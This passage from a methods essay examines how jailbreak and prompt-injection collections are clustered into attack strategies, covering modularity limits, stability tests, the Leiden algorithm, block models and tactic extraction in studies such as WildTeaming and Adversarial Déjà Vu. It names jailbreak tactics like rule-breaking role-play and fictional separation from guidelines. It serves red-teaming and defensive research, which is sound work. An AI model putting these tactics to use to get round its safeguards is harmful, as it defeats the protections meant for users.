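For yeast, the finer division lowered the modularity of the whole network from 0.740 to 0.677, so a search for the highest score would have rejected it. Yet each smaller group had more internal edges than expected by chance, which is modularity's own standard for a group. The problem is worse in larger networks. For a network of 409,687 products sold by Amazon, Fortunato and Barthélemy estimated that over 95 percent of the 1,684 published communities were small enough to need this check.

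The larger counts may also be wrong. An algorithm that maximises modularity will divide even a random graph, so it may divide a real group that has no subgroups. Fortunato and Barthélemy call the procedure unsafe but useful as an indication.

This test would be easy to run on the 11 named jailbreak communities. The tightest community should stay nearly whole, and the loosest is the most likely to combine several families. If the loosest did split, someone would still have to read the prompts to see whether the parts differ in strategy.

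### Changing the resolution

Another remedy is to multiply the degree tax by a number γ, the resolution parameter. Two groups then merge when

e_ij > γ d_i d_j / 2m

Ordinary modularity has γ = 1, and higher values produce smaller groups. If all edges in the jailbreak graph are again counted equally, the limit changes with γ as follows.

| γ | Largest fully linked groups that one edge merges |
|---|---|
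| 0.5 | 12 prompts each |
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 8 |
| 4 | 7 |
| 10 | 5 |

Even a tenfold increase only halves the limit. Kumpula and colleagues add that researchers have no principled way to know in advance which value is correct, and that no single value works if the groups vary widely in size.

Raising the resolution parameter γ separates small groups, but it also breaks up large, loose ones (Lancichinetti and Fortunato, 2011, *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection*). Any large group can be cut into halves with somewhat fewer edges between them than average, and a high enough γ splits the halves even when many edges connect them. One of the paper's examples contains two fully linked groups of 13 nodes and a group with random edges and an average degree of 100. Once the random group has more than about 230 nodes, every value of γ either merges the small groups or splits the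 large one.

This can happen at quite small sizes, which do not depend on the rest of the network. If each prompt in a loose community resembles ten others at random, the same formula implies that no single value of γ suits both that community and a pair of five-prompt groups once the community has more than about 25 prompts. The formula is meant for larger groups, so the true threshold may be somewhat higher, but the largest community in the first version of the jailbreak study had 43 prompts.

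Lancichinetti and Fortunato also tested γ on artificial networks of 10,000 nodes with known groups of 10 to 1,000 nodes. The groups were well separated, but every setting put at least 10 percent of the nodes in wrongly merged or split groups. The partitions found by the search scored higher than the correct ones, so the search did not cause the errors. Infomap, an algorithm based on random walks that has no resolution parameter, found the correct groups in these networks, though Lancichinetti and Fortunato suspect that it has a limit of its own in larger ones. When group sizes varied less than tenfold, the best settings of the adjustable methods did better than Infomap. The jailbreak communities range from a few prompts to more than 40, so they probably belong with the harder cases, where group sizes vary more.

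### Comparing with a fixed density

The limit depends on the size of the graph because m appears in the condition for merging. Traag, Van Dooren and Nesterov (2011), in *Narrow scope for resolution-limit-free community detection*, removed it. Their Constant Potts Model scores a partition by

sum over groups of [ e_c − γ n_c(n_c − 1)/2 ]

where e_c is the number of edges inside group c and n_c the number of nodes. (This is the version in *More sophisticated is not always better* (2025), a study of molecular simulations.) Here γ is a density. Two groups merge if the share of possible edges between them that actually exist is greater than γ. For two groups of ten with one edge between them, that share is 1 in 100, so they stay apart at any γ above 0.01, however many other prompts the collection contains.

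Traag and colleagues call a method resolution-limit-free if the best partition of the whole graph is still the best when we cut out some of its groups and partition them alone. They proved that their model has this property and modularity does not. A method with this property can still merge small groups, though, and their model merges two fully linked groups of ten when γ is below 0.01. *Axioms for Distanceless Graph Partitioning* (2023) objects that the definition does not fully address the problem that Fortunato and Barthélemy raised.

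A single density also suits groups of different kinds poorly. Suppose a collection contains two sets of three near-copies with one edge between them, and a looser family of 30 prompts that each resemble three others. The two small sets stay separate only if γ is above 0.11, since one of the nine possible edges between them exists. But the loose family has a density of only 0.10, so it breaks up at that setting. Lancichinetti and Fortunato found that their objection to γ in modularity also applies to the Constant Potts Model.

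The model has a practical advantage for prompts. *More sophisticated is not always better* applies it directly to the similarities between all pairs, without a threshold, so a pair at 0.49 counts for almost as much as one at 0.51. The researcher has to choose only one number, γ, which is easy to interpret. It is the level of similarity that the pairs in a group must exceed on average.

### Scanning several resolutions

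If no value of γ is correct in advance, a researcher can try many values and see which groups persist. In the ring of 24, the five-node groups stay whole and separate from a γ of about 1.1 up to about 20, which is good evidence that they are the natural units of that graph. Results from real data are seldom this clear. Kumpula and colleagues warn that trying many values can also make a network appear to have more levels of grouping than it does, because the method merges groups artificially at some values of γ.

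Choosing the partition with the highest modularity from the scan brings back the resolution limit. *Networked risk perception and behavioral bubbles* (2026), a study of towns during a pandemic, did this after running Louvain at 20 values of γ from 0.1 to 2.0. This is a reasonable way to search for a high score, but a partition that merges small groups can score higher than one that correctly separates them, as the 12 pairs score higher than the 24 groups.

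Traag and colleagues tested their model on networks they had built themselves, so they could calculate the best γ from the known sizes and densities of the groups. Nobody has this information for jailbreaks. With this γ, their model and adjusted modularity performed about equally well, and both did better than ordinary modularity. They describe finding a meaningful γ for a real network as an unsolved problem.

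Statistical models of the network can estimate the number of groups from the edges, but Good and colleagues note that several of these methods also have resolution limits.

### How many strategies there are

The number of strategies in a collection therefore depends partly on how finely the researcher divides the prompts. One person might count every prompt that gives the model a character to play as a single strategy, while another separates the prompts that threaten the character from those that give it a fictional world. Both descriptions can be accurate. Good and colleagues similarly argue that, for networks in general, we can call a merger wrong only if we have an idea of the right groups that does not come from the score. They add that nobody knows whether our intuitions about groups are consistent with one another.

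The purpose of the map sometimes settles how many groups to use. A moderator who wants to block copies of known texts needs small, tight groups. A developer who wants to know which kinds of argument get past the model's training may prefer a few broad groups, with rare strategies listed separately so that the larger groups don't absorb them. Readers need the similarity threshold, the value of γ and the number of edges to compare either count with one from another dataset.

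Using the same settings does not make strategy counts from datasets of different sizes comparable. If a team repeated the jailbreak study with ten times as many prompts and the same share of edges, it would have to raise γ about a hundredfold to keep the limit at ten prompts. Communities that had grown with the dataset would then be more likely to split, so the number of strategies could rise even if no one had invented a new one.

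## What a stable grouping proves

A researcher can keep the threshold, the resolution and every other setting the same and still get different groups the next time. If the same groups come back, researchers naturally take that as a sign that the groups are real. The argument's third premise is that the groups would come back in another run, in another sample or with another method. These are different tests, and a map of attacks can pass some and fail others.

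### Five ways to repeat the analysis

| What changes | What it means if the groups change too |
|---|---|
| The random seed | Chance picked this partition from several that the search could have returned |
| The sample of prompts | The groups depend on a few particular prompts |
| The clustering algorithm | The groups depend on what the algorithm counts as a group |
| The encoder or text distance | The groups depend on how the researcher measured similarity |
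| The whole collection | The groups describe one collection, not attacks in general |

The easiest test is to rerun the clustering with a different random seed. Shen and colleagues' jailbreak graph would probably give mostly the same groups each time, because most of its small communities seem to be disconnected from the rest of the graph, and Louvain never joins disconnected pieces. Where runs do disagree, either many partitions score almost the same or the algorithm misses better ones, and a better algorithm fixes only the second problem.

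Resampling is an easy test to pass when a collection contains many near-copies. A random sample of 80 percent keeps 16 of 20 near-identical prompts on average, and those 16 will form a group again. The test mainly catches groups that depend on one or two prompts, such as an intermediate version that links two families of text. Leaving out one source at a time is a harder test. On the PIAtlas map of prompt injections, random sampling would hardly affect the three clusters built from the ASB benchmark, but leaving out ASB would probably empty all three.

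Algorithms often disagree. Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and Clauset (2018), in *Evaluating Overfit and Underfit in Models of Network Community Structure*, ran 16 of them on 572 real networks, and some found ten times as many communities as others. More than one may be right, because algorithms have different aims. Rosvall, Delvenne and colleagues (2017), in *Different approaches to community detection*, distinguish four: cutting as few edges as possible, finding dense groups, grouping nodes with the same pattern of connections, and finding groups in which something moving along the edges tends to stay. Agreement is stronger evidence for a grouping when the algorithms have different aims. Louvain and greedy modularity both maximise modularity, so they could easily agree on a partition that has few merits besides high modularity.

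The PIAtlas scores suggest that the groups might change with the encoder. If they do, they partly reflect how the encoder measures similarity. Agreement between two encoders is reassuring only if they don't share a bias, such as a tendency to group text by topic.

A newly collected set of prompts is the best test, provided that it contains few copies of the old ones. People copy jailbreaks between forums, so a second team could find the same groups because it collected the same texts. But with few prompts in common, the two groupings are hard to compare directly. *Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) describes a way to compare them. The researcher assigns each new prompt to an old group, using either the nearest group centre or a classifier trained on the old groups, then clusters the new prompts from scratch and compares the two results. Von Luxburg warns that nobody quite knows what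 bias the classifier adds.

### A stable split where there are no clusters

Suppose a researcher runs k-means with two clusters on points scattered evenly over a rectangle two units long and one unit wide. The algorithm places two centres to minimise the average squared distance between each point and its nearest centre. Cutting the rectangle across the middle gives an average of 0.167, and cutting it lengthwise gives 0.354, so k-means cuts it across the middle.

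It will do the same with any large sample. By a rough calculation, only about 1 percent of the rectangle would change sides between two independent samples of 1,405 points, for an ARI of about 0.96. This result would pass nearly every test in the table, although the rectangle contains no clusters.

Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál, in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (2006), proved that this is what to expect in general. They imagine drawing two samples of m points from the same source, clustering each and extending both results to every possible point. The distance d between the two clusterings is the probability that a random pair of points is together in one and apart in the other. They then take the average over all samples:

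instability = E[ d(A(S₁), A(S₂)) ]

where A is the algorithm and S₁ and S₂ are the samples. An algorithm is stable if this average tends to 0 as the samples grow.

Their theorem concerns algorithms that minimise some objective, as k-means does, and whose results approach the best possible value as the sample grows. Such an algorithm is stable if only one clustering of the underlying distribution has that best value, because the clusterings from different samples all get close to that one, and so to each other. The proof doesn't require the data to contain clusters, or the researcher to have asked for the right number.

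Ben-David and colleagues give the example of a line segment filled evenly with points. For any number k, the best solution cuts the segment into k equal pieces, and there is only one way to do that. With enough data, k-means is therefore stable for 2, 20 and 200 clusters. They also point out that an algorithm that always puts everything into one cluster is perfectly stable.

If we shorten the rectangle to a square, vertical and horizontal cuts give the same average squared distance. Small chance differences in the sample then determine which cut is chosen, so the result is unstable. The square has the same number of clusters as the rectangle and differs only in its symmetry.

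### Real clusters that split differently each time

Symmetry can also make real clusters look unreliable. Suppose the data form four tight, equal clusters at the corners of a square, and the researcher asks for two clusters. On one sample, k-means joins the two left clusters and the two right ones. On the next, it joins the top two and the bottom two. Although the four original clusters are real, about half of all pairs of runs will combine them in completely different ways.

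Von Luxburg uses this example to explain why people like stability as a way to choose the number of clusters. Asking for five clusters is also unstable, because the algorithm has to split one of the four and could split any of them. Asking for four is stable, so the method picks the right number here, but only because the clusters are symmetric. If the two clusters on the left were closer to each other than to the rest, and likewise the two on the right, one way of pairing them would be best and asking for two would also be stable.

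Ben-David and colleagues show that a small change in the data can make a clustering stable even when it has the wrong number of clusters. For example, if half of the points lie evenly between 0 and 4 on a line and the other half between 12 and 16, k-means with three clusters has two equally good solutions, with centres at 2, 13 and 15 or at 1, 3 and 14, so the result is unstable. If slightly more than half of the points are in the right-hand interval, only the solution with centres at 2, 13 and 15 remains, and the researcher gets three stable clusters from data that contain two.

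Something similar could happen to a map of jailbreaks. Suppose there are only two strategies, with 52 and 48 percent of the prompts, and they are about equally spread out. An algorithm that always finds the best solution for three clusters will split whichever strategy is larger in the sample. With 2,500 randomly drawn prompts, that will be the 52 percent strategy about 98 percent of the time. A reader would therefore see the same three strategies in almost every sample, even though there are only two.

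### What real algorithms add

The theorem assumes an algorithm that always finds the best solution. Von Luxburg, who co-authored it, later described its most pessimistic interpretation as an artefact of this assumption and was "cautiously optimistic" about using stability to choose the number of clusters for k-means.

K-means, as normally run, starts from random centres and can get stuck short of the best grouping. When clusters are far apart and each has at least one starting centre, the centres tend to stay in the clusters where they began. If the researcher asks for too many clusters, at least one real cluster starts with two centres. Which one depends on the random start, so different runs split different clusters. Von Luxburg calls this "jumping" between solutions, distinguishes it from the "jittering" of a border that moves a little from sample to sample, and suspects that jumping matters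 more in practice.

Proofs exist only for a very simple case, two well-separated bell-shaped clusters on a line. With suitably chosen starting centres, k-means is stable when set to find two clusters. When set to find three, it is unstable because it splits either of the two clusters with a probability of about a half. Von Luxburg expects that, in general, the right number of clusters gives stable results, too many give unstable ones, and too few can give either.

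Better optimisation can make a bad number of clusters look more stable. A search that always finds the best partition, which Aref and colleagues recommend for modularity, stops the results from jumping between partitions, but that jumping is a warning that the number of clusters is too large.

The optimistic results also apply only to compact, roughly round clusters, about ten of them rather than a hundred, found by an algorithm like k-means. Von Luxburg leaves open whether the principle works for very different algorithms. The results therefore don't cover a Louvain partition with 131 communities, which has too many groups and uses a different kind of algorithm.

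A grouping can be stable even if there are no gaps between its groups. Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) found that unstable clusterings tend to have borders where the points are dense, but that some stable clusterings have such borders too. Von Luxburg considers the published examples of these stable clusterings artificial and thinks they will be rare in practice. For jailbreaks this may be too hopeful, since it doesn't seem unusual for a cloud of prompts to be longer in one direction than in the others, like the rectangle.

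An unstable grouping is stronger evidence against a map than a stable one is for it. If two runs assign the same prompts to different strategies, a reader has no reason to prefer the published version. If the runs agree, they may have found real strategies, but the agreement may also come from the shape of the data, copying, or patterns specific to one dataset.

Real clusters can still give unstable groupings. Four real clusters can look unstable if the researcher asks for two, and a poor search or a sample so small that it misses the rare strategies can have the same effect. Prompts that combine two strategies will move between groups even when the strategies themselves are clear. Stability is much stronger evidence of real clusters when the groups reappear in independently written prompts, or when comparable data without such clusters give clearly less stable groups.

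### A procedure for testing a map

These tests need computing time but no new methods. *Do Waders, Swimmers, and Divers Exist?* (2026), a study of how visitors move around theme parks, ran k-means from 300 random starts, clustered 1,000 samples each containing 80 percent of the data, and compared k-means with two other algorithms. A similar procedure for jailbreaks could go as follows.

1. Choose the settings and the partition to publish before running any test.
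2. Run the algorithm at least 100 times on the full collection, with a different seed each time.
3. Draw several hundred random samples of 80 percent of the prompts. Rebuild the graph for each sample and cluster it.
4. For each pair of prompts i and j, calculate how often they fall together:

   C_ij = (runs that put i and j in the same group) / (runs that include both i and j)

5. Measure the agreement between partitions with AMI, counting only the prompts that both partitions include.
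6. Repeat the analysis with one source left out at a time, then with another algorithm, another encoder and, if possible, a new collection. Report each result separately.
7. Run the same tests on a comparison set, such as ordinary prompts, divided into about the same number of groups.

An 80 percent sample includes both members of a given pair only 64 percent of the time, so dividing by the total number of runs in the fourth step would make even prompts that always cluster together when both are sampled look unstable.

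Researchers have to judge how much to disturb the data. Von Luxburg notes that too small a change makes every result look stable, while too large a change destroys the structure they are looking for. The comparison set matters too, because instability scores can rise with the number of clusters even when the data have no real clusters. If ordinary prompts gave an AMI as high as the jailbreaks did, the stability of the jailbreak groups would not need an explanation specific to jailbreaks.

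### Stability for each group

A single average can hide a bad group. Hennig observed that the same clustering may contain some very stable clusters and some extremely unstable ones, and proposed measuring each separately. For every resampled run, the method finds the new cluster most similar to the original one, using the Jaccard coefficient:

J(A, B) = (prompts in both A and B) / (prompts in A or B or both)

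Suppose 20 members of a community are in the sample, and the closest new community contains 18 of them and six other prompts. The coefficient is 18/26, or 0.69. The community's score is the average coefficient over all runs, and 100 runs are usually enough.

*Clusterwise cluster stability assessment by resampling*, the R Documentation page on software for Hennig's method, treats a value of 0.5 or less as a sign that the cluster has dissolved. Its guidelines advise against trusting clusters that average below 0.6. Between 0.6 and 0.75, there may be a pattern in the data, but it is very doubtful which points belong to it. A valid, stable cluster should average at least 0.75, and a highly stable one at least 0.85.

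If nine of the 11 named jailbreak communities scored 0.95 and the other two scored 0.35, the average would still look fine at 0.84, even though two of the strategies in the published table had dissolved. With a score for each community, readers could keep the nine and drop the two.

The usual form of Hennig's method draws samples with replacement, so the same prompt can appear twice. In a graph of jailbreaks, a repeated prompt looks like a copied one and would gain an edge that isn't in the original data. Counting repeats once, as the software does by default, or sampling without replacement is safer. Very small communities remain a problem with either approach, because a set of three prompts will often lose one or two members, leaving little evidence of whether the three belong together.

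According to the same documentation, inflexible clustering methods may produce clusters that are stable but not valid. Each half of the evenly filled rectangle would get a Jaccard score well above 0.85.

### Tests on other kinds of text

Recent tests suggest that clusters of text are only moderately stable. *One note in three* (2026) grouped findings about AI scribes, programs that write clinical notes, after reducing the data to fewer dimensions with UMAP, which depends partly on chance. Three UMAP seeds gave 17, 20 and 21 clusters, and the ARI between pairs of runs averaged 0.73. *TriTopic* (2026) reports almost the same figure, about 0.72, for standard methods of finding topics in text. That figure may be biased low because the paper promotes a rival method, but the agreement with *One note in three* makes it more believable. Both figures are well below the 0.96 that an empty rectangle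 would get.

Changing the settings affected the clusters more than changing the seed. *One note in three* also tried 24 combinations of three parameters and got between 17 and 54 clusters. The largest group it published, 111 findings about allergies and medication, stayed whole in only one of the 24 and split into smaller groups in the rest. Finer settings split the same material without otherwise rearranging it, so the theme was probably real. The number of groups was much less certain, and *One note in three* reports this instability alongside its count.

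The problem remains when a language model sorts the texts. *Agentic Clustering* (2026) uses a team of AI agents to propose and revise categories. Across three seeds, the number of categories for posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, averaged 119 with a standard deviation of 20. Agreement with the human labels varied little, with an average ARI of 0.448 and a standard deviation of 0.022. Two runs can match the labels equally well and still differ from each other, so checking whether the grouping is stable requires comparing the runs directly.

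Miller and Alexander (2025) ran one of the more thorough tests in *Moving Past Single Metrics*. They clustered the embeddings of 30,000 political Twitter biographies into one to 20 groups and used AMI to check the results in three ways. They changed the seed 100 times, clustered 100 random samples of 80 percent of the biographies, and clustered the full set 100 times with a random fifth of the embedding's 384 numbers left out. Leaving out some of the numbers is a mild version of changing the encoder, and it shows whether a grouping depends on a few of them.

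Miller and Alexander also track how the groups change as the number of groups increases. For each new group, they find the largest share of its members that came from a single group in the previous partition, then average these shares. The average shows whether a new partition reorganises the texts or only subdivides the existing groups. It doesn't show whether a subdivision is meaningful, because splitting a group in half at random also produces two groups that each come entirely from one old group. They describe stability as a precursor to meaningful groups, not a guarantee of them.

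None of these tests used jailbreak prompts, and a general search of the literature on text-cluster stability found none that did, although a narrower search might. The families of near-copies in Shen and colleagues' graph would probably form more stable clusters than ordinary text, at least while the near-copies remained in the data.

### Combining many runs

When runs disagree, a researcher can combine them. Lancichinetti and Fortunato (2012), in *Consensus clustering in complex networks*, describe the following method.

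1. Run the algorithm many times on the graph.
2. Build a new graph in which the weight between two nodes is the fraction of runs that put them together.
3. Delete every edge whose weight is below a chosen threshold. A node that would lose all its edges keeps its strongest.
4. Run the same algorithm on the new graph, as many times as before.
5. Stop if all the partitions are identical. Otherwise, go back to the second step.

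In most of their calculations, one round was enough. They tested the method on artificial networks of 1,000 and 5,000 nodes with built-in groups, combining 150 partitions for each. For all four algorithms they plotted, including Louvain, the consensus was closer to the built-in groups than single runs were. Gains levelled off at about 50 runs. The best threshold depended on the algorithm, and for Louvain it was low.

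They also repeated the whole process 20 times on two real networks, a worm's nerve cells and physics papers linked by citations. The consensus partitions generally agreed with one another more than the highest-modularity partitions did. Putting everything in one group would be even more stable, so they checked that the consensus remained faithful to the runs it came from. At reasonable thresholds, it was often closer to those runs than they were to each other.

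Consensus clustering can undo some mergers caused by the resolution limit. Lancichinetti and Fortunato consider a network of several hundred tight groups with ten nodes each, joined by random edges. Maximizing modularity merges neighbouring groups, but different runs merge different ones, so any two linked groups end up together in only about one run in ten. Discarding pairings that occur in fewer than 30% of runs leaves the original groups.

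Taking a consensus across runs works because the wrong mergers vary from run to run. But when a rare strategy has an edge to only one larger family and merging the two raises modularity, good runs will all wrongly merge them, and the consensus will keep the error.

The method runs until the partitions agree, so its final agreement is also no evidence of stability. Researchers using it should report how well the original runs agreed before being combined. Zamani Esfahlani and colleagues recommend a version that needs no threshold. It compares how often two nodes are grouped together with how often they would be if the nodes were shuffled among the groups, then looks for groups of pairs that exceed this expectation.

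### What the Leiden algorithm repairs

Some bad groups come from Louvain itself. *From Louvain to Leiden* (Traag, Waltman and van Eck, 2018) showed that the algorithm can return a community whose parts have no connection to each other. Suppose an intermediate prompt is the only link between two families of text in one community. Later in the run, the prompt moves to another community where it has more edges. No edges now connect the two families, but they stay in the same community because Louvain moves only one prompt at a time at this stage, and moving any remaining prompt would separate it from most of its edges. Once Louvain has merged the community into a single node, it can no longer separate the families.

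Traag and colleagues tested this on six real networks with between about 317,000 and 39 million nodes. They called a community badly connected if their own algorithm, Leiden, could raise the modularity by splitting it. After one pass of Louvain, 23 percent of the communities in a network of Amazon products were badly connected, as were 16 percent in a network of computer science co-authors. Usually only about 1 percent were completely disconnected. Starting Louvain again from its own result, which people do to raise the modularity, made this worse, and the disconnected share in the co-author network rose to 16 percent.

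Leiden adds a step before it shrinks communities to nodes. It breaks each community into single nodes, merges them again only where they are well connected, and shrinks the resulting groups instead of the whole community. If a community contains two families with no links between them, they become separate nodes that later steps can move into different communities. Traag and colleagues proved that every Leiden community is connected. They also proved that repeatedly running the algorithm from its own results leads to a partition in which moving any part of a community elsewhere cannot raise the score. A single pass does not guarantee this, and after one pass Leiden left more communities badly connected than Louvain did.

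Leiden was also faster and reached slightly higher modularity, such as 0.8387 against 0.8262 in the network of computer scientists. There is little reason to prefer Louvain for a new study. The loosest named communities in the jailbreak graph would be the ones to check, although a graph of 1,405 prompts may be less affected than networks with hundreds of thousands of nodes.

But when Leiden maximises modularity, it still merges small groups in large graphs and finds high scores in data without classes, because these faults come from modularity. Leiden also makes random choices, so researchers need to compare its runs as they would Louvain's.

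### Methods that can answer "no groups"

Unlike Louvain and k-means, statistical inference offers a good way to report that a collection contains no groups. The physicist Tiago Peixoto, a leading advocate of this approach, contrasts such "inferential" methods with "descriptive" ones. The usual tool is a stochastic block model, which assumes that each node belongs to a hidden group and that the chance of an edge between two nodes depends only on their groups. The researcher looks for the groups that best explain the observed edges. A common variant also allows some nodes to have more edges than others.

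Rosvall and colleagues list the advantages of using a model. Researchers have to state what counts as signal and what counts as noise, so they can ask whether random variation in the edges could explain a pattern. They can also use the model to predict missing edges, and they have several ways to estimate the number of groups from the data.

One of these is minimum description length, which counts the bits needed to describe the graph. For example, a graph might have 20 prompts in two sets of ten, with every possible edge inside the sets and none between them. Describing it without groups means giving the number of edges and then specifying which 90 of the 190 pairs have one, which takes about 193 bits in a simple scheme. With two groups, it takes 20 bits to record which set each prompt belongs to and about 18 more to give the numbers of edges inside each set and between them. This information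 determines every edge, so the total is about 38 bits and the groups are clearly worth including.

In a random graph, some divisions into groups also shorten the description of the edges by chance, but they rarely save as many bits as it takes to record the groups. The shortest description then puts all the nodes in a single group, which means the method has found no groups.

The comparison depends on how well the model suits the graph. Rosvall and colleagues note that block models treat edges as independent once the groups are known, whereas edges in real networks tend to form triangles. This tendency is especially strong in similarity graphs. The evenly filled square, for example, has 1,405 points and the same density as the jailbreak graph. With the same simple scheme, describing its edges takes about 41,500 bits without groups and about 34,000 with the square cut into 16 cells, including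 the bits that record which cell each point is in. Fitting a block model would therefore produce groups in the square, where there are none.

To separate strategies from mere closeness, the model would need to include closeness, or better still copying, as an alternative explanation for the edges.

Block models do well in comparisons on other networks. Ghasemian and colleagues removed some edges from each of their 572 networks, ran the algorithms on the rest and tested how well the resulting groups predicted the missing edges. Many methods fitted the remaining edges too closely. A block model with minimum description length was the best general choice, though other methods beat it on some networks. Predicting edges is useful when a network is incomplete, for example when some friendships were never recorded. In a graph of prompts, however, missing edges don't need to be predicted, because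 anyone who has the two texts can calculate their similarity.

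## Whether each attack belongs to only one class

Louvain, Leiden and k-means put every prompt in exactly one group. The fourth premise of the argument is that each attack really does belong to only one class. This is false for the many jailbreaks that combine several techniques. The premise could still be a useful simplification, as when a library shelves a book about two subjects under one of them. But the library only needs to help people find the book, while a developer may use a map of attacks to decide what to repair.

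### What a partition does to combined attacks

Suppose a collection has 30 prompts, of which ten use only technique A, ten use only technique B, and ten use both. Let the similarity of two prompts be the number of techniques they share divided by the number of different techniques they use between them. Two prompts with the same techniques then have a similarity of 1. A prompt that uses both techniques has a similarity of 0.5 to a prompt that uses only one, and an A-only prompt has a similarity of 0 to a B-only prompt.

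At a threshold of 0.6, edges join only prompts that use exactly the same techniques. The graph splits into three pieces, and Louvain returns three groups of ten, one of which contains the prompts that combine both techniques. A reader would probably count three strategies, each making up a third of the collection, but there are only two techniques, and each occurs in two thirds of the prompts.

At a threshold of 0.4, the combined prompts also have edges to all the others, which makes 335 edges in total.

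| Partition | What it does | Q |
|---|---|---|
| A-only with five combined prompts, B-only with the other five | Separates prompts with identical techniques | 0.127 |
| A-only with all ten combined prompts, B-only alone | Splits technique B across two groups | 0.108 |
| Three groups of ten | Splits both techniques and gives the combination its own group | 0.055 |
| All 30 together | Hides the difference between A and B | 0 |

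The partitions with the highest modularity separate prompts that are exactly alike. Each combined prompt has 29 edges, so the expected number of edges between any two of them is 29²/670, or 1.26. The actual number is only one, so each pair placed in the same group lowers the score. Any five of the ten combined prompts can go with the A-only prompts, so 252 partitions tie for the highest modularity. Across these partitions, two combined prompts share a group only 44 percent of the time, while a combined prompt and any given A-only prompt share one 50 percent of the time.

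A researcher who records how often each pair of prompts is grouped together would see from those 50 percent figures that the ten combined prompts land in each of two groups half the time. However, a prompt that fits neither group well could show the same pattern, so someone would have to read the prompts to tell whether they fit both groups or neither.

This collection is best described as a cover, which is a grouping that allows overlaps. One group has the 20 prompts with A, another has the 20 with B, and the prompts that combine A and B belong to both. However, an algorithm that allows overlaps can also fit more noise. With two groups, each prompt has three possible memberships instead of two, so there are about 190,000 times as many ways to group the 30 prompts.

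### How often attacks combine techniques

The best count of attacks that combine classes comes from research on prompt injections. The PIAtlas taxonomy in *SoK* labels stretches of text rather than whole attacks, so an attack that claims authority and also imitates a system message gets both labels. Damianakis and Psounis compare this with the periodic table, in which each element has one place but a molecule can contain several elements.

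The median template among the 4,663 clustered uses two of the six classes and three of the 34 techniques. Only 38.3 percent use a single class, and none uses more than five. Some classes rarely occur alone. Obfuscation, which disguises the text, is the only class in 4 of the 252 templates that use it, and constraints on the form of the response are the only class in 3 of 391. A partition handles such classes poorly because it must either group their templates by the other classes present or form a group for each common pairing.

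The counts depend on what qualifies as a technique. PIAtlas counts a plain command as one, and nearly every injection contains a command, so "two classes" may mean a command plus one other technique. The proportions also depend on the choice of datasets, since near-copies from the ASB benchmark make up a large share of the templates. But even a much lower share of combined attacks would matter to someone who treats each group as a separate weakness.

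### Clustering the tactics instead of the prompts

One way to avoid this problem is to break each prompt into its techniques before clustering. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) did this for two large collections of conversations between users and chatbots, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. Its models and prompts are now outdated, but its procedure is still a clear example of the approach.

1. The researchers took single-turn conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged as harmful. They kept the prompts that drew a harmful answer from a lightly safety-trained model, 16,854 in all.
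2. They read about 200 of these prompts and wrote a list of 35 tactics with definitions.
3. GPT-4 reduced each prompt to its underlying request, then listed every tactic in it, quoting an excerpt for each. It could add new tactics if it defined them.
4. The researchers embedded the definitions and merged similar ones into clusters, using a threshold of 0.75.

They ran the same analysis on other sources, including the first version of Shen and colleagues' jailbreak collection.

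| Source | Prompts | Mentions per prompt | Tactic mentions | Clusters of tactics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both chat collections | 16,854 | 6.3 | 105,438 | 5,688 |
| WildChat alone | 8,981 | 6.9 | 62,218 | 3,903 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M alone | 7,873 | 5.5 | 43,220 | 2,526 |
| Shen and colleagues' jailbreaks | 666 | 6.6 | 4,378 | 510 |
| HH-RLHF, a safety training set (sample) | 500 | 1.8 | 884 | 66 |

A prompt can appear in as many clusters as it has tactics, so nobody has to decide which tactic matters most. Clustering the tactics' definitions also removes much of the request and the original wording, so prompts that express the same idea in very different words are more likely to end up in the same cluster.

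Clustering the 666 jailbreak prompts with edit distance and Louvain had produced 74 communities. Breaking the same prompts into tactics, with an average of more than six per prompt, produced 510 clusters. The two results are compatible because the first counts families of text and the second counts descriptions of tactics, but they would give very different answers if used as the number of strategies.

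The clusters now depend on GPT-4's descriptions, and GPT-4 had instructions to be exhaustive. It found nearly two tactics per prompt even in the HH-RLHF training data. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* concludes from this low figure that the data is not adversarial enough, but the figure may also reflect how many "tactics" GPT-4 finds in a fairly ordinary request. The starting list of tactics included asking politely and adding instructions about style, which many harmless requests also do. Some of the six tactics in the average jailbreak are probably just as ordinary.

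The threshold of 0.75 also produces questionable groupings. In one published example, a cluster about playing a rule-breaking character includes a definition about threatening the model's existence. It also includes one about inventing a fictional separation between the model and its guidelines, which would fit at least as well in a neighbouring cluster about fictional scenarios. So these clusters, like clusters of prompts, can merge different tactics and separate similar ones.

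The total of 5,688 clusters also doesn't look final. The two chat collections have 6,429 clusters when counted separately, only 741 more than when combined. If combining them only merged the clusters they shared, about 13 percent of the combined clusters occur in both. Another collection would probably add thousands more, either because users keep inventing tactics or because GPT-4 keeps describing old ones in new ways.

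### A dictionary of recurring skills

Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) propose in *Adversarial Déjà Vu* that most new jailbreaks recombine skills from earlier attacks. If so, a fairly short list of skills could describe a very large number of attacks. They used an automated pipeline to extract the skills from 32 papers on attacks and compress them into what they call a dictionary of primitives.

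The method is sparse dictionary learning. It represents each item as a weighted sum of a few entries from a shared list, much as a painter mixes many colours from a few tubes of paint. If x is the embedding of a skill and p₁, p₂ and so on are the primitives, then

x ≈ w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_Kp_K

where K is the number of primitives and most of the weights w are zero. In its usual form, the method looks for the primitives and weights that minimise

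‖x − (w₁p₁ + … + w_Kp_K)‖² + λ(|w₁| + … + |w_K|)

added up over all items. The first part measures how badly the sum reproduces the item. The second part charges for using weights, and a larger λ leaves fewer of them above or below zero.

K-means is a restricted version of the same idea, in which each item must use exactly one entry with a weight of 1. Suppose two primitives are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a new skill lies at (0.8, 0.6). The dictionary describes it exactly, as 0.8 of the first primitive plus 0.6 of the second. K-means with centres at the same two points assigns it to (1, 0) and doesn't record its similarity to (0, 1).

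According to the *Adversarial Déjà Vu* project page, the researchers extracted 16,901 skills from papers dated November 2022 to November 2024 and compressed them into about 397 primitives. To test whether old skills explain new attacks, they built the dictionary from attacks published before 15 August 2024 and tried it on later ones. On average, it reconstructed each later skill from about five to seven primitives. As they added more attacks to the dictionary, its score for explaining unseen skills rose, then levelled off at about 4.3 to 4.4. They take this as evidence that attackers are producing less and less that is new.

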